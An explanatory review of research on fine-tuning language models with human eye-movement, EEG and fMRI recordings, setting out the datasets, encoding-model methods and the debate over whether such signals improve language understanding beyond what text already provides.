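# Training language models on human brain and eye-movement data: does it help them understand language?

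## What is recorded from readers and listeners, and how a model can be trained on it

A language model is a computer program that learns the patterns of a language from large quantities of text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. Since the 2010s, some researchers in computational linguistics and cognitive neuroscience have also tried training such programs on human signals, which are physiological measurements of people reading or listening. These signals are eye movements and brain recordings made with electroencephalography (EEG), magnetoencephalography (MEG) or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The researchers reason that understanding leaves traces in the eyes and the brain, and that a model trained on these traces might learn something that text lacks. Critics doubt that the recordings contain anything a model cannot learn from text, and some doubt that higher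 test scores after such training would amount to understanding. Part of the disagreement depends on what the instruments can detect.

In *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*, Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018) had people wearing EEG caps read the sentence "Lincoln was the first Republican president". If a person instead read it in an fMRI scanner, one word every half second, the sentence would last three seconds. The scanner would produce an image of the whole brain every two seconds, with one number for each of tens of thousands of small cubes, or voxels, so the sentence would span one and a half images. The response to "Lincoln" would peak about six seconds after the word appeared, when the sentence had been off the screen for three seconds and the person was reading something else. Merlin and Toneva (2026) allow for this delay in their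 analysis in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*.

Many of the experiments use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Given the same sentence, BERT turns each word into a list of 768 numbers and revises that list in twelve successive layers. A researcher can copy every number at every layer, without noise or delay, as often as necessary, but it is much harder to establish what the numbers stand for.

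### What the instruments measure

An eye-tracker shines infrared light at the eyes and films them. During reading, the eyes rest on a word (a fixation) for about 200 milliseconds on average, then jump to another (a saccade). Readers skip some words, mostly short ones. About 10 to 15 per cent of fixations go back to an earlier part of the text, according to a review by Hollenstein, Barrett and Beinborn (2020), *Towards best practices for leveraging human language processing signals*.

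Researchers compute several standard durations for each word from the raw eye positions. Suppose a reader fixates "Republican" for 220 milliseconds, fixates it again for 130, moves on to "president", and then jumps back to "Republican" for another 160. The first-fixation duration is 220 milliseconds. The gaze duration, which covers everything before the eyes first leave the word, is 350. The total reading time is 510. Psychologists associate early measures, such as the first two, with recognising the word, and late measures, such as total reading time, with reinterpreting the sentence.

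Eye-tracking has excellent timing and almost no delay (the ZuCo equipment took 500 samples a second), but the data are hard to interpret. A long fixation indicates that something was hard, but not what it was. Word length and frequency, which anyone can compute from text, explain much of the variation in fixation times. Reading time also depends on the reader's purpose. In the ZuCo experiment, people took 7.2 seconds per sentence when they read biographical sentences normally, and 4.2 seconds when they only had to check similar sentences for one type of fact. Individuals also differ a great deal. In the normal condition, the quickest reader averaged 4.1 seconds per sentence and the slowest 11.7.

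EEG measures voltage changes on the scalp caused by currents from active neurons. It tracks brain activity to the millisecond, but the skull blurs the signal. *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language* (Abdou, 2022) puts EEG's spatial resolution at centimetres.

One way to analyze an EEG recording is to split the signal into frequency bands and measure the power in each. In their review, Hollenstein, Barrett and Beinborn associate theta activity (4–8 Hz) with cognitive control and working memory, alpha (8–12 Hz) with attentiveness, beta (12–30 Hz) with decisions about relevance, and gamma (30–100 Hz) with emotion. They regard the links between these bands and language specifically as hypotheses that need more work.

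The other is to average the signal over many presentations of the same kind of event, which brings out regular responses. The best known in language research is the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. Its size depends on how well the word fits what came before. In an example from Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), *Language Cognition and Language Computation Human and Machine Language Understanding*, "ship" evokes a smaller N400 after "captain" than after "apple". This makes the N400 useful for studying comprehension, but it is hard to measure in natural reading because the eyes have usually moved on within 400 milliseconds. In the ZuCo data, the visual response to the next fixation overlaps the N400.

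EEG is noisy because eye movements and muscles produce voltages that are often larger than the brain's. The ZuCo team used nine of its 128 electrodes only to estimate and subtract these voltages. MEG measures the magnetic fields of the same neural currents. Skull and scalp distort magnetic fields less than electric ones, so MEG keeps the fine timing and locates activity to within millimetres. But MEG is expensive, and in 2020 there were few MEG recordings of people reading ordinary text.

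fMRI measures the oxygen level of the blood. When a brain area is in use more blood flows to it, and the scanner picks up the change in each voxel. The location is precise and the timing poor. Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions Involved in Different Story Reading Subprocesses*, showed their readers a word every half second and took an image every two seconds, so each image spans four words. The response to any one word persists for about eight seconds, which at that pace is the time it takes to read sixteen words. A single voxel value therefore mixes the effects of a sentence or two, and the shape of the response differs from one part of the brain to another. Activity from vision, movement and unrelated thought adds to the mixture. Many studies reduce it by keeping only voxels in the language network, the left frontal and temporal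 areas that respond to language and little to other kinds of thought.

### What a language model computes

A model's representation of a word or passage is the list of numbers it computes for that text. Older systems used a fixed table, in which "bank" had the same list in every sentence. In BERT and its successors, the list depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets a different list when it means the side of a river than when it means a lender.

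This works through attention. At each layer the program compares every word with every other, turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one, called attention weights, and rebuilds each word's representation as an average using those weights. The result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q and K hold the lists of numbers to compare, V holds the lists to average, d is the length of the lists in K, and softmax converts scores into shares. In the Lincoln sentence, "president" might draw a large share from "Republican" and a small one from "the".

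Training adjusts a model's internal settings in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of text and needs no human labels. BERT's pretraining hid 15 per cent of the words and adjusted the settings step by step so that the model gave the hidden words higher probability. Models of the GPT family learn to predict the next word instead. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset with a narrower aim, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Researchers also use language tasks like this one to test whether an earlier change to the model helped, and a task used this way is called a downstream task. Brain-tuning is fine-tuning in which the aim is to predict brain recordings better.

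### The encoding model

To compare a model with a brain, researchers need a way to get from 768 numbers per word to a blood-oxygen value per voxel. The usual bridge is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain recordings from a language model's representations. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, give the general procedure, and Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, a typical application to language:

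1. Run the text of the experiment through the language model and copy out the representations. Oota and colleagues gave the model a context of at most 20 words and took 768 numbers per word from each layer.
2. Match words to images. Several words fall within each image, so researchers average or smooth their representations. To allow for the slow blood response they also attach the representations from earlier images. Merlin and Toneva join each image's words to those of the five images before it, which for BERT makes 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers per image. Stacked up, these rows form a table X.
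3. Find weights W such that the product XW comes close to Y, the recorded voxel values. Each voxel gets its own column of weights.
4. Set aside part of the recording, such as one run of the scanner or one story, before the fitting. Multiply its X by W to predict the brain activity.
5. Correlate the prediction with the real recording in each voxel. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match in shape and 0 is no relation. The average over voxels is the brain score, which many papers call "brain alignment".

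The fitting in step 3 normally uses ridge regression, which chooses W to minimise ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖². The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and researchers set its strength λ by trying several values on parts of the training data. Without the penalty, a regression with 4,608 columns and about 1,200 images can reproduce its training recordings exactly, including the noise, and then predict new ones badly.

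As a toy example, suppose the representation is a single number and there is one voxel. In four training images the representation is 1, 2, −1, −2 and the voxel's responses are 3, 3, −1, −5. For a single feature, the ridge weight is the sum of the products, 3 + 6 + 1 + 10 = 20, divided by the sum of the squared features, 10, plus the penalty λ. With λ = 0 the weight is 2, and with λ = 2.5 it shrinks to 20/12.5 = 1.6. For four held-out images with representations 1, 1, −1, −1, the smaller weight predicts 1.6, 1.6, −1.6, −1.6. If the voxel's actual responses are 3, −1, 1, −3, the correlation is about 0.45. A weight of 2 would give the same correlation, since correlation ignores scale. With thousands of features the penalty does matter, because it changes the features' relative weights.

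Whether a brain score of 0.45 is good depends on how much of the voxel's activity any model could predict. The noise ceiling is the highest brain score any model could reach, given how noisy the recordings are. There are two common ways to estimate it. If the same person hears the same story several times, only the part of the response that recurs is predictable in principle, because an encoding model makes the same prediction every time. Where there are no repeats, researchers predict one person's recordings from other people's and take that accuracy as the ceiling. This is only an estimate, because a good model could in principle beat a prediction from a few noisy brains. Oota and colleagues divide the correlation by the ceiling to get a normalised score. If the ceiling in the toy case were 0.6, the normalised score would be 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. Real voxels are often far noisier, and both Oota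 and colleagues and Merlin and Toneva discard only those with an estimated ceiling of 0.05 or less.

The procedure assumes that a linear mapping is enough to relate the language model's representations to the recorded data, an assumption Abdou calls a linking hypothesis. It is convenient, and it limits how much of the match can come from the regression rather than the language model.

### Four routes into a model

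An encoding model learns only W and leaves the language model unchanged. Training on human signals lets the signals affect the language model itself, and researchers have done this in four ways. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025) surveys them for eye movements. The practical difference between them is whether they still need the signal once the model is in use, when there is normally no reader with an eye-tracker.

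The most direct way to use the signal is to supply it as an extra input. In the master's thesis *Can humans help BERT gain “confidence”?*, Agrawal (2022) multiplied the number of times a reader fixated a word by the sum of four of the reading durations, then rescaled the result to between 0 and 100. A new layer in BERT converted that score into 768 numbers, which were added to the 768 numbers representing the word. EEG data was supplied in the same way, after Agrawal averaged 32 sets of readings from 105 electrodes into one number per word. Other researchers reorder the word representations to match the order in which a reader looked at the words.

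A model that takes brain or eye-movement signals as input needs a signal for every new sentence. Without new recordings, the signal can come from a dictionary that stores the average signal for each word, so that "president" always gets the same value, or from a second model that predicts eye movements from text. Either substitute makes the system usable, but it can supply only what was learned from the original recordings.

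A signal can instead be a target that the model learns to predict alongside its main task. In the brain-tuning setup of Merlin and Toneva the language model has two outputs, one that predicts words and one that predicts voxels, and training minimises a combined error:

L = 0.1 × L(language) + 10 × L(brain)

L(language) is the usual word-prediction error. L(brain) is the negative of the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, so a lower error means a closer match to the brain. The voxel output resembles the W of an encoding model, except that training also uses its errors to adjust the language model's own parameters. Eye movements can be used in the same way. One system in the survey by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues learned to answer multiple-choice questions while also predicting how long people spent on each part of the text. After training, the extra output can be removed,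 and the model runs on text alone.

Training a model to predict a signal can change the model for reasons unrelated to the signal's content, because the model processes the experiment's text again and any added objective changes its weights. A shuffled control accounts for these effects by repeating the same training with the signals assigned to the wrong text. Merlin and Toneva did this by permuting the order of the fMRI images, which breaks the link between what a person read and their brain activity but leaves the text, the images and the training procedure unchanged. Hollenstein, Barrett and Beinborn recommend comparing signals used as extra inputs with random numbers of the same size, and comparing eye movements with plain word frequency.

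Human signals can also guide a model's attention weights, on the idea that it should give more weight to the words people concentrate on. Whether the model still needs those signals after training depends on the design. In one version, a penalty during training pushes the model's attention towards the human pattern. The eye-tracking sentences train only the attention part, a separate dataset trains the rest, and the finished model needs no human signal. In another version, the signal changes the attention scores each time the model runs. Agrawal subtracted 10,000 from the score of every word the reader had skipped, which reduces that word's share of attention to practically zero. For "he won the Nobel prize", that could leave only "won", "Nobel" and "prize" to determine the label "award". Such a model needs gaze data, real or predicted, for every sentence.

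The most recent method uses the signal as a reward. Chatbot developers often train a separate reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe one system that added reading measures to the reward model, and a related one that used eye movements to help build the pairs of better and worse answers from which a chatbot learns. The finished chatbot needs only text as input, but during training the reward model has to score far more new answers than people could read with an eye-tracker. Both systems used gaze that another program had predicted from the text.

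### The main datasets

Most of the experiments use a few sets of recordings. ZuCo, the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus, combines EEG and eye-tracking from 12 native English speakers who read film-review and Wikipedia sentences at their own pace. Its makers wanted to replace some of the slow work of labelling text by hand with signals from people reading it. In comprehension checks, readers answered 88 per cent of the multiple-choice questions on the Wikipedia sentences correctly, and their ratings of the films matched the existing labels about 80 per cent of the time. A second round added 18 readers, and *Reading Task Classification Using EEG and Eye-Tracking Data* (2021) covers both rounds.

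The main fMRI dataset is the Harry Potter set, for which Wehbe and colleagues scanned nine people as they read chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. All nine already knew the books or films. The team dropped one reader because of faults in the data. Aw and Toneva (2022), in *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*, count 5,176 words in the chapter and 25,000 to 31,000 voxels in each reader's brain.

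The Moth Radio Hour dataset uses autobiographical stories told to a live audience. Six people each read and heard the same 11 stories, and in the reading sessions each word stayed on the screen for as long as the speaker had taken to say it. Ten stories are used to fit models, and the eleventh, which each person read twice and heard twice, is used to test them (Chen, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening*).

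| Dataset | Signal | People | Material | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZuCo 1.0 | EEG, eye-tracking | 12 | Single sentences, read | 1,107 sentences (21,629 words) |
| ZuCo 2.0 | EEG, eye-tracking | 18 | Single sentences, read | 739 sentences (15,138 words) |
| Harry Potter | fMRI | 8 | One chapter, read | 1,211 images |
| Moth Radio Hour | fMRI | 6 | 11 stories, read and heard | 4,028 images for reading, 4,028 for listening |
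| Larger Moth set | fMRI | 8 | 27 stories, heard | 11,543 images (6.4 hours) |
| English podcasts | fMRI | 3 | About 95 stories, heard | About 33,000 images (20 hours) |
| Cephalonauts One | fMRI | 3 | French podcast, heard | 30 hours |

fMRI researchers have moved toward recording many hours from a few people, as in the last three sets. They usually fit a separate encoding model to each brain, and the number of images from that person limits the fit. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) used the larger Moth set. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used the podcast recordings, in which the three listeners heard each test story five or ten times so that averaging could remove noise. The newest set, *Cephalonauts One* (2026), has 30 hours from each of its three French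 listeners. But three listeners are a thin basis for claims about readers and listeners in general. Even the longest of these recordings is tiny compared with the text used to train language models, which runs to billions of words for BERT and far more for its successors.

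## The view that human signals are knowledge a model lacks

The case for training a language model on recordings of so few people is that those people understand what they read. Agrawal puts this most openly, in the first chapter of the 2022 University of Sussex thesis. In steps, the argument runs:

1. People understand language, and they manage it without training on vast amounts of data. Agrawal calls the brain "an effortless language machine".
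2. Reading leaves measurable traces of comprehension. EEG and eye-tracking let researchers record how the brain responds to natural text and search the response for patterns of comprehension.
3. Models trained on text lack something that people have. Agrawal grants that transformers, the attention-based family to which BERT belongs, lead on many language tasks, but holds that they do not understand language.
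4. People can therefore supply what is missing. "Since we are the domain experts", Agrawal writes, people should be able to lend models their domain knowledge, as a step towards "true artificial language understanding models".

As evidence that brain recordings carry traces of comprehension, Agrawal cites neuroscience experiments. Theta activity rose as people understood sentences in real time, and gamma activity rose 400 to 600 milliseconds after readers met a factual error. Readers had to understand the statement to notice the error, so the recording must depend on comprehension in some way.

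Other researchers in the programme claim less. Hollenstein, Barrett and Beinborn agree that models lack abilities people use automatically, but they treat the signals as a source of useful features. They describe the time a reader spends on a word as a proxy for mental processing, call the reported gains modest, and ask for comparisons with strong baselines before anyone credits the signal for a gain. In *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* (2021), Hollenstein, Renggli and colleagues hoped that EEG would give models a "human inductive bias". An inductive bias is a learning program's tendency to prefer some solutions over others when several fit the training data. For example, in a few hundred film reviews, the word "dull" and a certain actor's name might both predict a bad review. If readers' brains respond more distinctively to "dull", adding the EEG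 to the training data could steer a model towards relying on that word rather than the name.

Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, describe the human brain as the only available system that understands language. Researchers can test specific abilities, such as matching a verb to its subject, but high-level meaning is hard to test, and brain recordings might stand in for such a test. Because researchers do not agree on any theory of how the brain processes language, Toneva and Wehbe work from the data instead. They value the recordings as a source of knowledge that no expert can write down, which is nearly the opposite of Agrawal's appeal to domain experts.

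It was easier in 2020 than it is now to give examples of what language models lack. Hollenstein, Barrett and Beinborn named two weaknesses models then had: working out whom a pronoun refers to and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Hollenstein, Renggli and colleagues added negation and reviews with mixed verdicts, and cited the view that training on text alone was reaching diminishing returns. Models trained mainly on text have since become good at all four tasks. The claim that models lack something holds up better for small speech models, which learn from audio. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva cite evidence that these models represent how words sound much more than what they mean.

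### How the programme developed

The work began as neuroscience. In 2008 Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University asked nine people in an fMRI scanner to think about 60 concrete nouns, and averaged several scans for each noun. A program that represented each noun only by its statistics in a large body of text predicted the scans well enough to distinguish the right one from a wrong one, so text and brain activity evidently shared some structure.

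In 2014, Alona Fyshe, Mitchell and colleagues used text to build a list of numbers for each word, as others had, but also required the lists to predict brain activity. These lists agreed better with behavioural measures of word meaning than lists built from text alone. This was an early case of brain recordings changing a computer's representation of language, though only of single words.

Meanwhile, computational linguists were working with eye movements. Hollenstein, Barrett and Beinborn list fourteen language tasks on which someone had reported a gain from gaze data, the earliest being text summarisation in 2009. Maria Barrett of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues followed in 2016 with part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), and others used gaze to detect sarcasm. ZuCo, released in 2018, gave these researchers EEG and eye movements for the same words.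 The Zurich group that made it then tested both on classifying sentiment and on identifying relations between people and things. Hollenstein, Renggli and colleagues preferred EEG to gaze because EEG reflects language processing more directly, and to fMRI because EEG's timing is fine enough for single words.

Brain-tuning in its present form dates from *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, in which Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) fine-tuned BERT on fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading a chapter of Harry Potter. For each fMRI image, they gave BERT the 20 words the person had read in the ten seconds before it. To check whether BERT had merely learned one reader's peculiarities, they froze the version tuned on the most predictable reader and fitted only a new output layer for each of the others. The frozen model, with these new layers, still predicted the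 other readers' brain activity better than the original BERT did.

Toneva then set up a group called Bridging AI and Neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. The slides of a 2022 talk, *Why do large language models align with human brains*, divide the group's programme into two halves: "data-driven brain-guided NLP" (natural language processing, the engineering of programs that handle language) and computational models of the mind. In 2024 Toneva moved from text to speech, working with Omer Moussa and with Dietrich Klakow of Saarland University, and they coined the term "brain-tuning". Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, continued that work with a separate model for each listener. In the same year *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*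 extended the approach to several languages. Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025), in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, applied it to video, using recordings of people watching the sitcom *Friends*. They targeted the superior temporal sulcus, a brain region important for social processing.

Researchers later moved to fMRI, but in 2020 Hollenstein, Barrett and Beinborn thought eye-tracking had the most in its favour. It was cheap, its data were easy to match to single words, decades of psychology research supported its measures, and it had produced small but consistent gains across tasks. They considered the existing fMRI datasets too small for a model to learn from directly.

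Three changes probably account for the shift to fMRI. Models like BERT can represent a whole passage, which researchers can match to a slow fMRI image without working out which word caused which part of the response. Laboratories also released much longer fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Finally, the aim of the research changed. Toneva's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) proposes studying AI models the way biologists study mice and fruit flies, as complex systems to perturb. Brain-tuning makes the model a better stand-in for the brain, and for that purpose it matters where in the brain activity occurs, which eye movements don't show and EEG shows poorly. Work on gaze has continued, as the 2025 survey by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues shows.

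A few researchers also pursue this work partly because brain-like models might be more robust or safer. In a 2022 seminar summarised by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, the doctoral student Alex Murphy pointed to computer vision, where training models to predict neural data can make them more robust and their mistakes more natural. Murphy's title, "Brain + NLP > NLP?", left open whether the same would hold for language. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, includes fine-tuning on brain data among several ways neuroscience might make AI safer.

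*Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar attempt with moral judgement, in which a team fine-tuned language models on brain scans from people reasoning about moral questions. A team member commented under the post that the models without any fine-tuning had slightly higher brain scores, though the difference was within the margin of error. The team had made few runs, so this is weak evidence either way, but it gives no sign that the tuning made the models more brain-like.

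### Expert knowledge and recordings of experts

In engineering, "domain knowledge" usually means something an expert can state. A linguist can write down the rule that an English verb agrees with its subject, not the nearest noun, and can explain why "the keys to the cabinet are missing" is correct. An annotator can label a sentence about a Nobel Prize "award". Other experts can check and correct the rule or the label.

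ZuCo contains knowledge of this sort, because in one of its reading tasks people pressed a key to answer whether a sentence contained a given relation, such as an award. The equipment also recorded their scalp voltages, but these can't serve as instruction the way the key presses can, because the reader cannot inspect them, explain them or notice that one is wrong. Hollenstein, Barrett and Beinborn make a similar point about eye movements. They write that gaze can never be a "gold annotation" (a set of labels treated as the right answers), however many readers take part, because there is no single correct way to read a sentence.

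Agrawal's argument has a gap, because people can understand language without recordings of them containing instruction in language. A chess champion's heart rate may jump at the decisive moment of a game. That jump depends on the champion's understanding of chess, just as gamma activity may depend on a reader's understanding of a sentence, but few people would call a printout of the heart rate chess knowledge.

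Experts on these signals also disagree about how to interpret them. Agrawal cites work in which gamma activity rose at factual errors. Hollenstein, Renggli and colleagues cite an experiment in which gamma activity was higher for well-formed sentences than for sentences with violations of meaning. Both findings may be right, because the two kinds of anomaly differ, but a model builder could not turn them into a simple rule. The N400 is much better studied, but even there Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, report competing interpretations. Some researchers think it reflects how predictable a word was, and others think it reflects how hard the word was to fit into the meaning so far. Language models are already trained to predict words, so if the N400 mainly tracks predictability, it would add little to what they already compute.

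The argument also relies on people learning language from comparatively little of it, but the recordings come from people who already know the language. The readers in the first ZuCo dataset were adults aged 22 to 54 who had finished learning English long before they were recorded. Nothing in the argument explains why recordings of skilled reading would pass on people's efficiency at learning language to a model.

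Defenders have a good reply to much of this, which is that training does not require anyone to interpret the signal. Suppose a toy model has one setting, w, which equals 0.5. A word enters as the number 2, and the model's prediction for a voxel is 2w, which is 1. The recorded value is 3. The squared error is (2w − 3)², and its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as w changes, is 4(2w − 3) = −8. The minus sign means that a larger w would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, training moves w to 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9, and the prediction rises to 1.8. The calculation works without anyone knowing what the 3 stands for. Brain-tuning repeats it for millions of settings and tens of thousands of voxels, so it can in principle use regularities that no neuroscientist has described. This possibility makes Toneva and Wehbe's version attractive, and the finding by Schwartz and colleagues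 that tuning on one reader helped to predict others suggests that readers share some regularities.

The reply has a drawback, though, because the procedure will fit whatever numbers it receives. If a shuffled control pairs the same word with the value −1 from another passage, the gradient is 4(1 + 1) = 8, and training moves w to 0.1 just as readily. A recording can improve a model's language only if its values vary with the text in a way that matters for language and the model has not already learned the same thing from text. Researchers can judge an expert's rule by reading it, but they can test a recording only by training the model on it and comparing the result with suitable controls. Training may also go wrong unnoticed, as when EEG led one of Agrawal's models to give very high attention to the word "the".

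The reply also weakens the appeal to human understanding. If training needs only informative numbers, they need not come from a being that understands anything. Moussa and colleagues tested this by tuning speech models towards the representations of a larger speech model instead of towards fMRI. The brain-tuned versions generally scored higher, except on emotion recognition. This favours brains over the larger model as a source of training targets, but that conclusion does not rely on the people in the scanner having understood the stories.

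### What the papers mean by "understanding"

The last step of Agrawal's argument is a model that truly understands language, and other papers in the programme describe similar goals. Wang and colleagues explain in their review that "understanding" has a narrower sense in computer science than in the study of the mind. Computer scientists use "natural language understanding" to mean processing language for some application, such as translation or summarising. A researcher who reports better understanding can therefore mean a higher score on a task. The table compares the wording of several papers with the tests they used.

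| Work | What the title or text speaks of | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Toneva and Wehbe | A model that can "better understand language" | Choosing the correct form of a verb or reflexive pronoun in 13 sentence types |
| Schwartz and colleagues | "Brain-relevant bias" | Prediction of brain activity; standard language tasks, to check for harm |
| Hollenstein, Renggli and colleagues | "Human-level language understanding", as a distant aim | Sentiment of film-review sentences; relations in Wikipedia sentences |
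| Agrawal | "True artificial language understanding models" | Sorting Wikipedia sentences into eight relation types |
| Moussa and colleagues | "Semantic understanding" | Speech recognition, speech sounds, word identity, sentence type, sequence understanding, emotion |
| Policzer and colleagues | "Social cognition" | Sarcasm detection in sitcoms |
| Merlin and Toneva | "Linguistic competence" | How often one version of a model beats another on tests of many linguistic phenomena |

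Toneva and Wehbe's result is the oldest of those described as better understanding, and it involved no training on recordings. They found that BERT's early layers predicted brain activity better when one layer gave equal attention to every word instead of using its learned pattern. They then gave the altered models sentences such as "the game that the guard hates [is/are] bad" and checked whether they rated the correct verb as more likely. Altered models did significantly better than the original on eight of the 13 sentence types. But in the published results, those eight gains came from three different alterations. The alteration with the most gains, four, did worse than the original on another sentence type (0.74 accuracy against 0.79). Subject-verb agreement is a matter of grammar, and a model could get it right without understanding what the sentence means.

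Others made the claim a little stronger when they repeated it. Hollenstein, Barrett and Beinborn describe the experiment as fine-tuning BERT to align with brain recordings, and take it to indicate a transfer of knowledge from human language processing to machines. They add that the improvements were very small and that nobody had confirmed them on other datasets. Toneva's dissertation, *Bridging Language in Machines with Language in the Brain* (2021), is more measured. Its abstract presents the first evidence that recordings of people reading can improve a language model's "generalization performance", meaning its accuracy on material it has not trained on.

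Moussa and colleagues make the most explicit claim, since "semantic understanding" is in their title. To find out which of their tasks draw on meaning, they tuned the speech models towards the representations of two text models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, and looked at which scores rose most. These were the scores for identifying speech sounds and predicting a sentence's phonetic type, neither of which sounds much like a test of meaning. Meaning does help people to hear, though. Wang and colleagues recount George Miller's finding that listeners recognise a word in noise more easily when it is part of a sentence. A gain on speech sounds could therefore come equally from better use of meaning or better use of sound.

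Moussa and colleagues also ran a more direct test, comparing a word's representation with those of a similar-sounding word and a word related in meaning, for instance "divine" with "divide" and with "god". After brain-tuning, representations in the later layers shifted towards meaning. This is evidence about how the models represent individual words, but not about whether they follow a story any better.

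Some recent work uses more exact wording. Merlin and Toneva write of linguistic competence, which their grammatical and other linguistic tests can reasonably be said to measure. Toneva's 2026 essay is less exact. It describes a brain-tuned model as a "better general listener", but the evidence it gives there is that such models predict brain activity for new people and new stories. Agrawal began with the hope of true understanding but concedes at the end of the thesis that the models "might lack an actual understanding of language". Agrawal still hopes that they will correlate better with human comprehension.

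## The view that text is enough

The first rival view starts from the success of models trained only on text, which already predicted brain recordings well when Agrawal wrote. On this view, brain recordings are useful for evaluating language models but poor for training them, because text already contains what a model needs, in far larger quantities than recordings could supply.

Someone who holds this view can accept Agrawal's premise that people understand language and that models should learn from them. Text already lets models do this, since people write so that others can learn from them. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) describes a vocabulary as a stock of abstractions that many people built up together. Very few people could invent number words, for example, but anyone who learns the language gets them ready-made. An fMRI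 image, by contrast, records one person's blood flow, and nobody organized it for others to learn from.

### Brain scores that come from reading text

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, fitted encoding models to each of 43 existing language models. The brain recordings came from three experiments. Two used fMRI, one while people read short passages and the other while people listened to stories of about five minutes. The third used electrocorticography (ECoG), which records activity through electrodes on the surface of the brain, while people read sentences. The best model overall was GPT2-xl, which has 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings). It reached close to 100 per cent of the noise ceiling on the passages and the sentences, and 32 per cent on the stories.

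These percentages are much higher than the raw correlations because the ceilings were low, at 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Performance on GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging grammar and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. This suggests that models became more similar to the brain by getting better at predicting text, the task they are trained on.

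In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) asked 50 people to guess each next word of a 30-minute podcast from the ten words before it. People were right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". GPT-2 tended to give high probabilities to the words that people guessed easily (r = 0.79).

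Nine epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes listened to the same podcast. GPT-2's representations predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 that a fixed table of word representations could not predict. This advantage over the fixed table came from context. It disappeared when the team replaced each word's representations with their average over the podcast, so that "monkey" had the same list of numbers every time.

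Many of these studies have only a few participants, but *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) found a similar partial match in 102 people, who each spent two hours in fMRI and MEG scanners.

All of these models had read far more than any person. To test whether that mattered, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words. They chose 100 million because it is near the upper end of estimates of how many words a child hears by age ten. The 100-million-word model predicted fMRI recordings of people reading passages as well as the fully trained GPT-2 did (p = 0.99), and the two models trained on less text did worse. None of the test sentences occurred in the training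 text. The comparison with a child is loose, though, because training went through the 100 million words many times, for a total of 1.87 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Some of the match comes from a model's design. In the experiments of Schrimpf and colleagues, GPT2-xl averaged about 51 per cent of the ceiling before any training, when its parameters were random. Hosseini and colleagues found that this score depends on how the random parameters are chosen. Untrained GPT-2 scored about zero when they drew all the parameters from one bell curve. Either way, training on text, without any brain recordings, raised the score.

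### Larger models and longer recordings

If the match comes from learning language, better language models should match the brain better. They do, up to a point. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth compared OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on the 20-hour podcast recordings. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the brain score by about 4.4 per cent, until the gains stopped at around 30 billion.

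The three researchers suspect that the regression caused the plateau. Their encoding model used each representation at four different delays, which gives 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 columns for the 30-billion-parameter model and 36,864 for the 66-billion-parameter model. They had 33,000 brain images for fitting, so only the larger model had more columns than images. Recording more brain activity helped much more than enlarging the model did. With the smallest OPT model, ten times as many stories raised the score by 122 per cent.

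Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, asked whether models also build their representations in the same order as the brain. They compared 17 language models (a longer version of the paper has 22) with MEG recordings of three people who each listened to 10 hours of audiobook. They used regression to predict the models' representations from the MEG signal, the reverse of what an encoding model does. For each of nine layers, they found the moment after a word began when this prediction was most accurate, and correlated that moment with the layer's depth.

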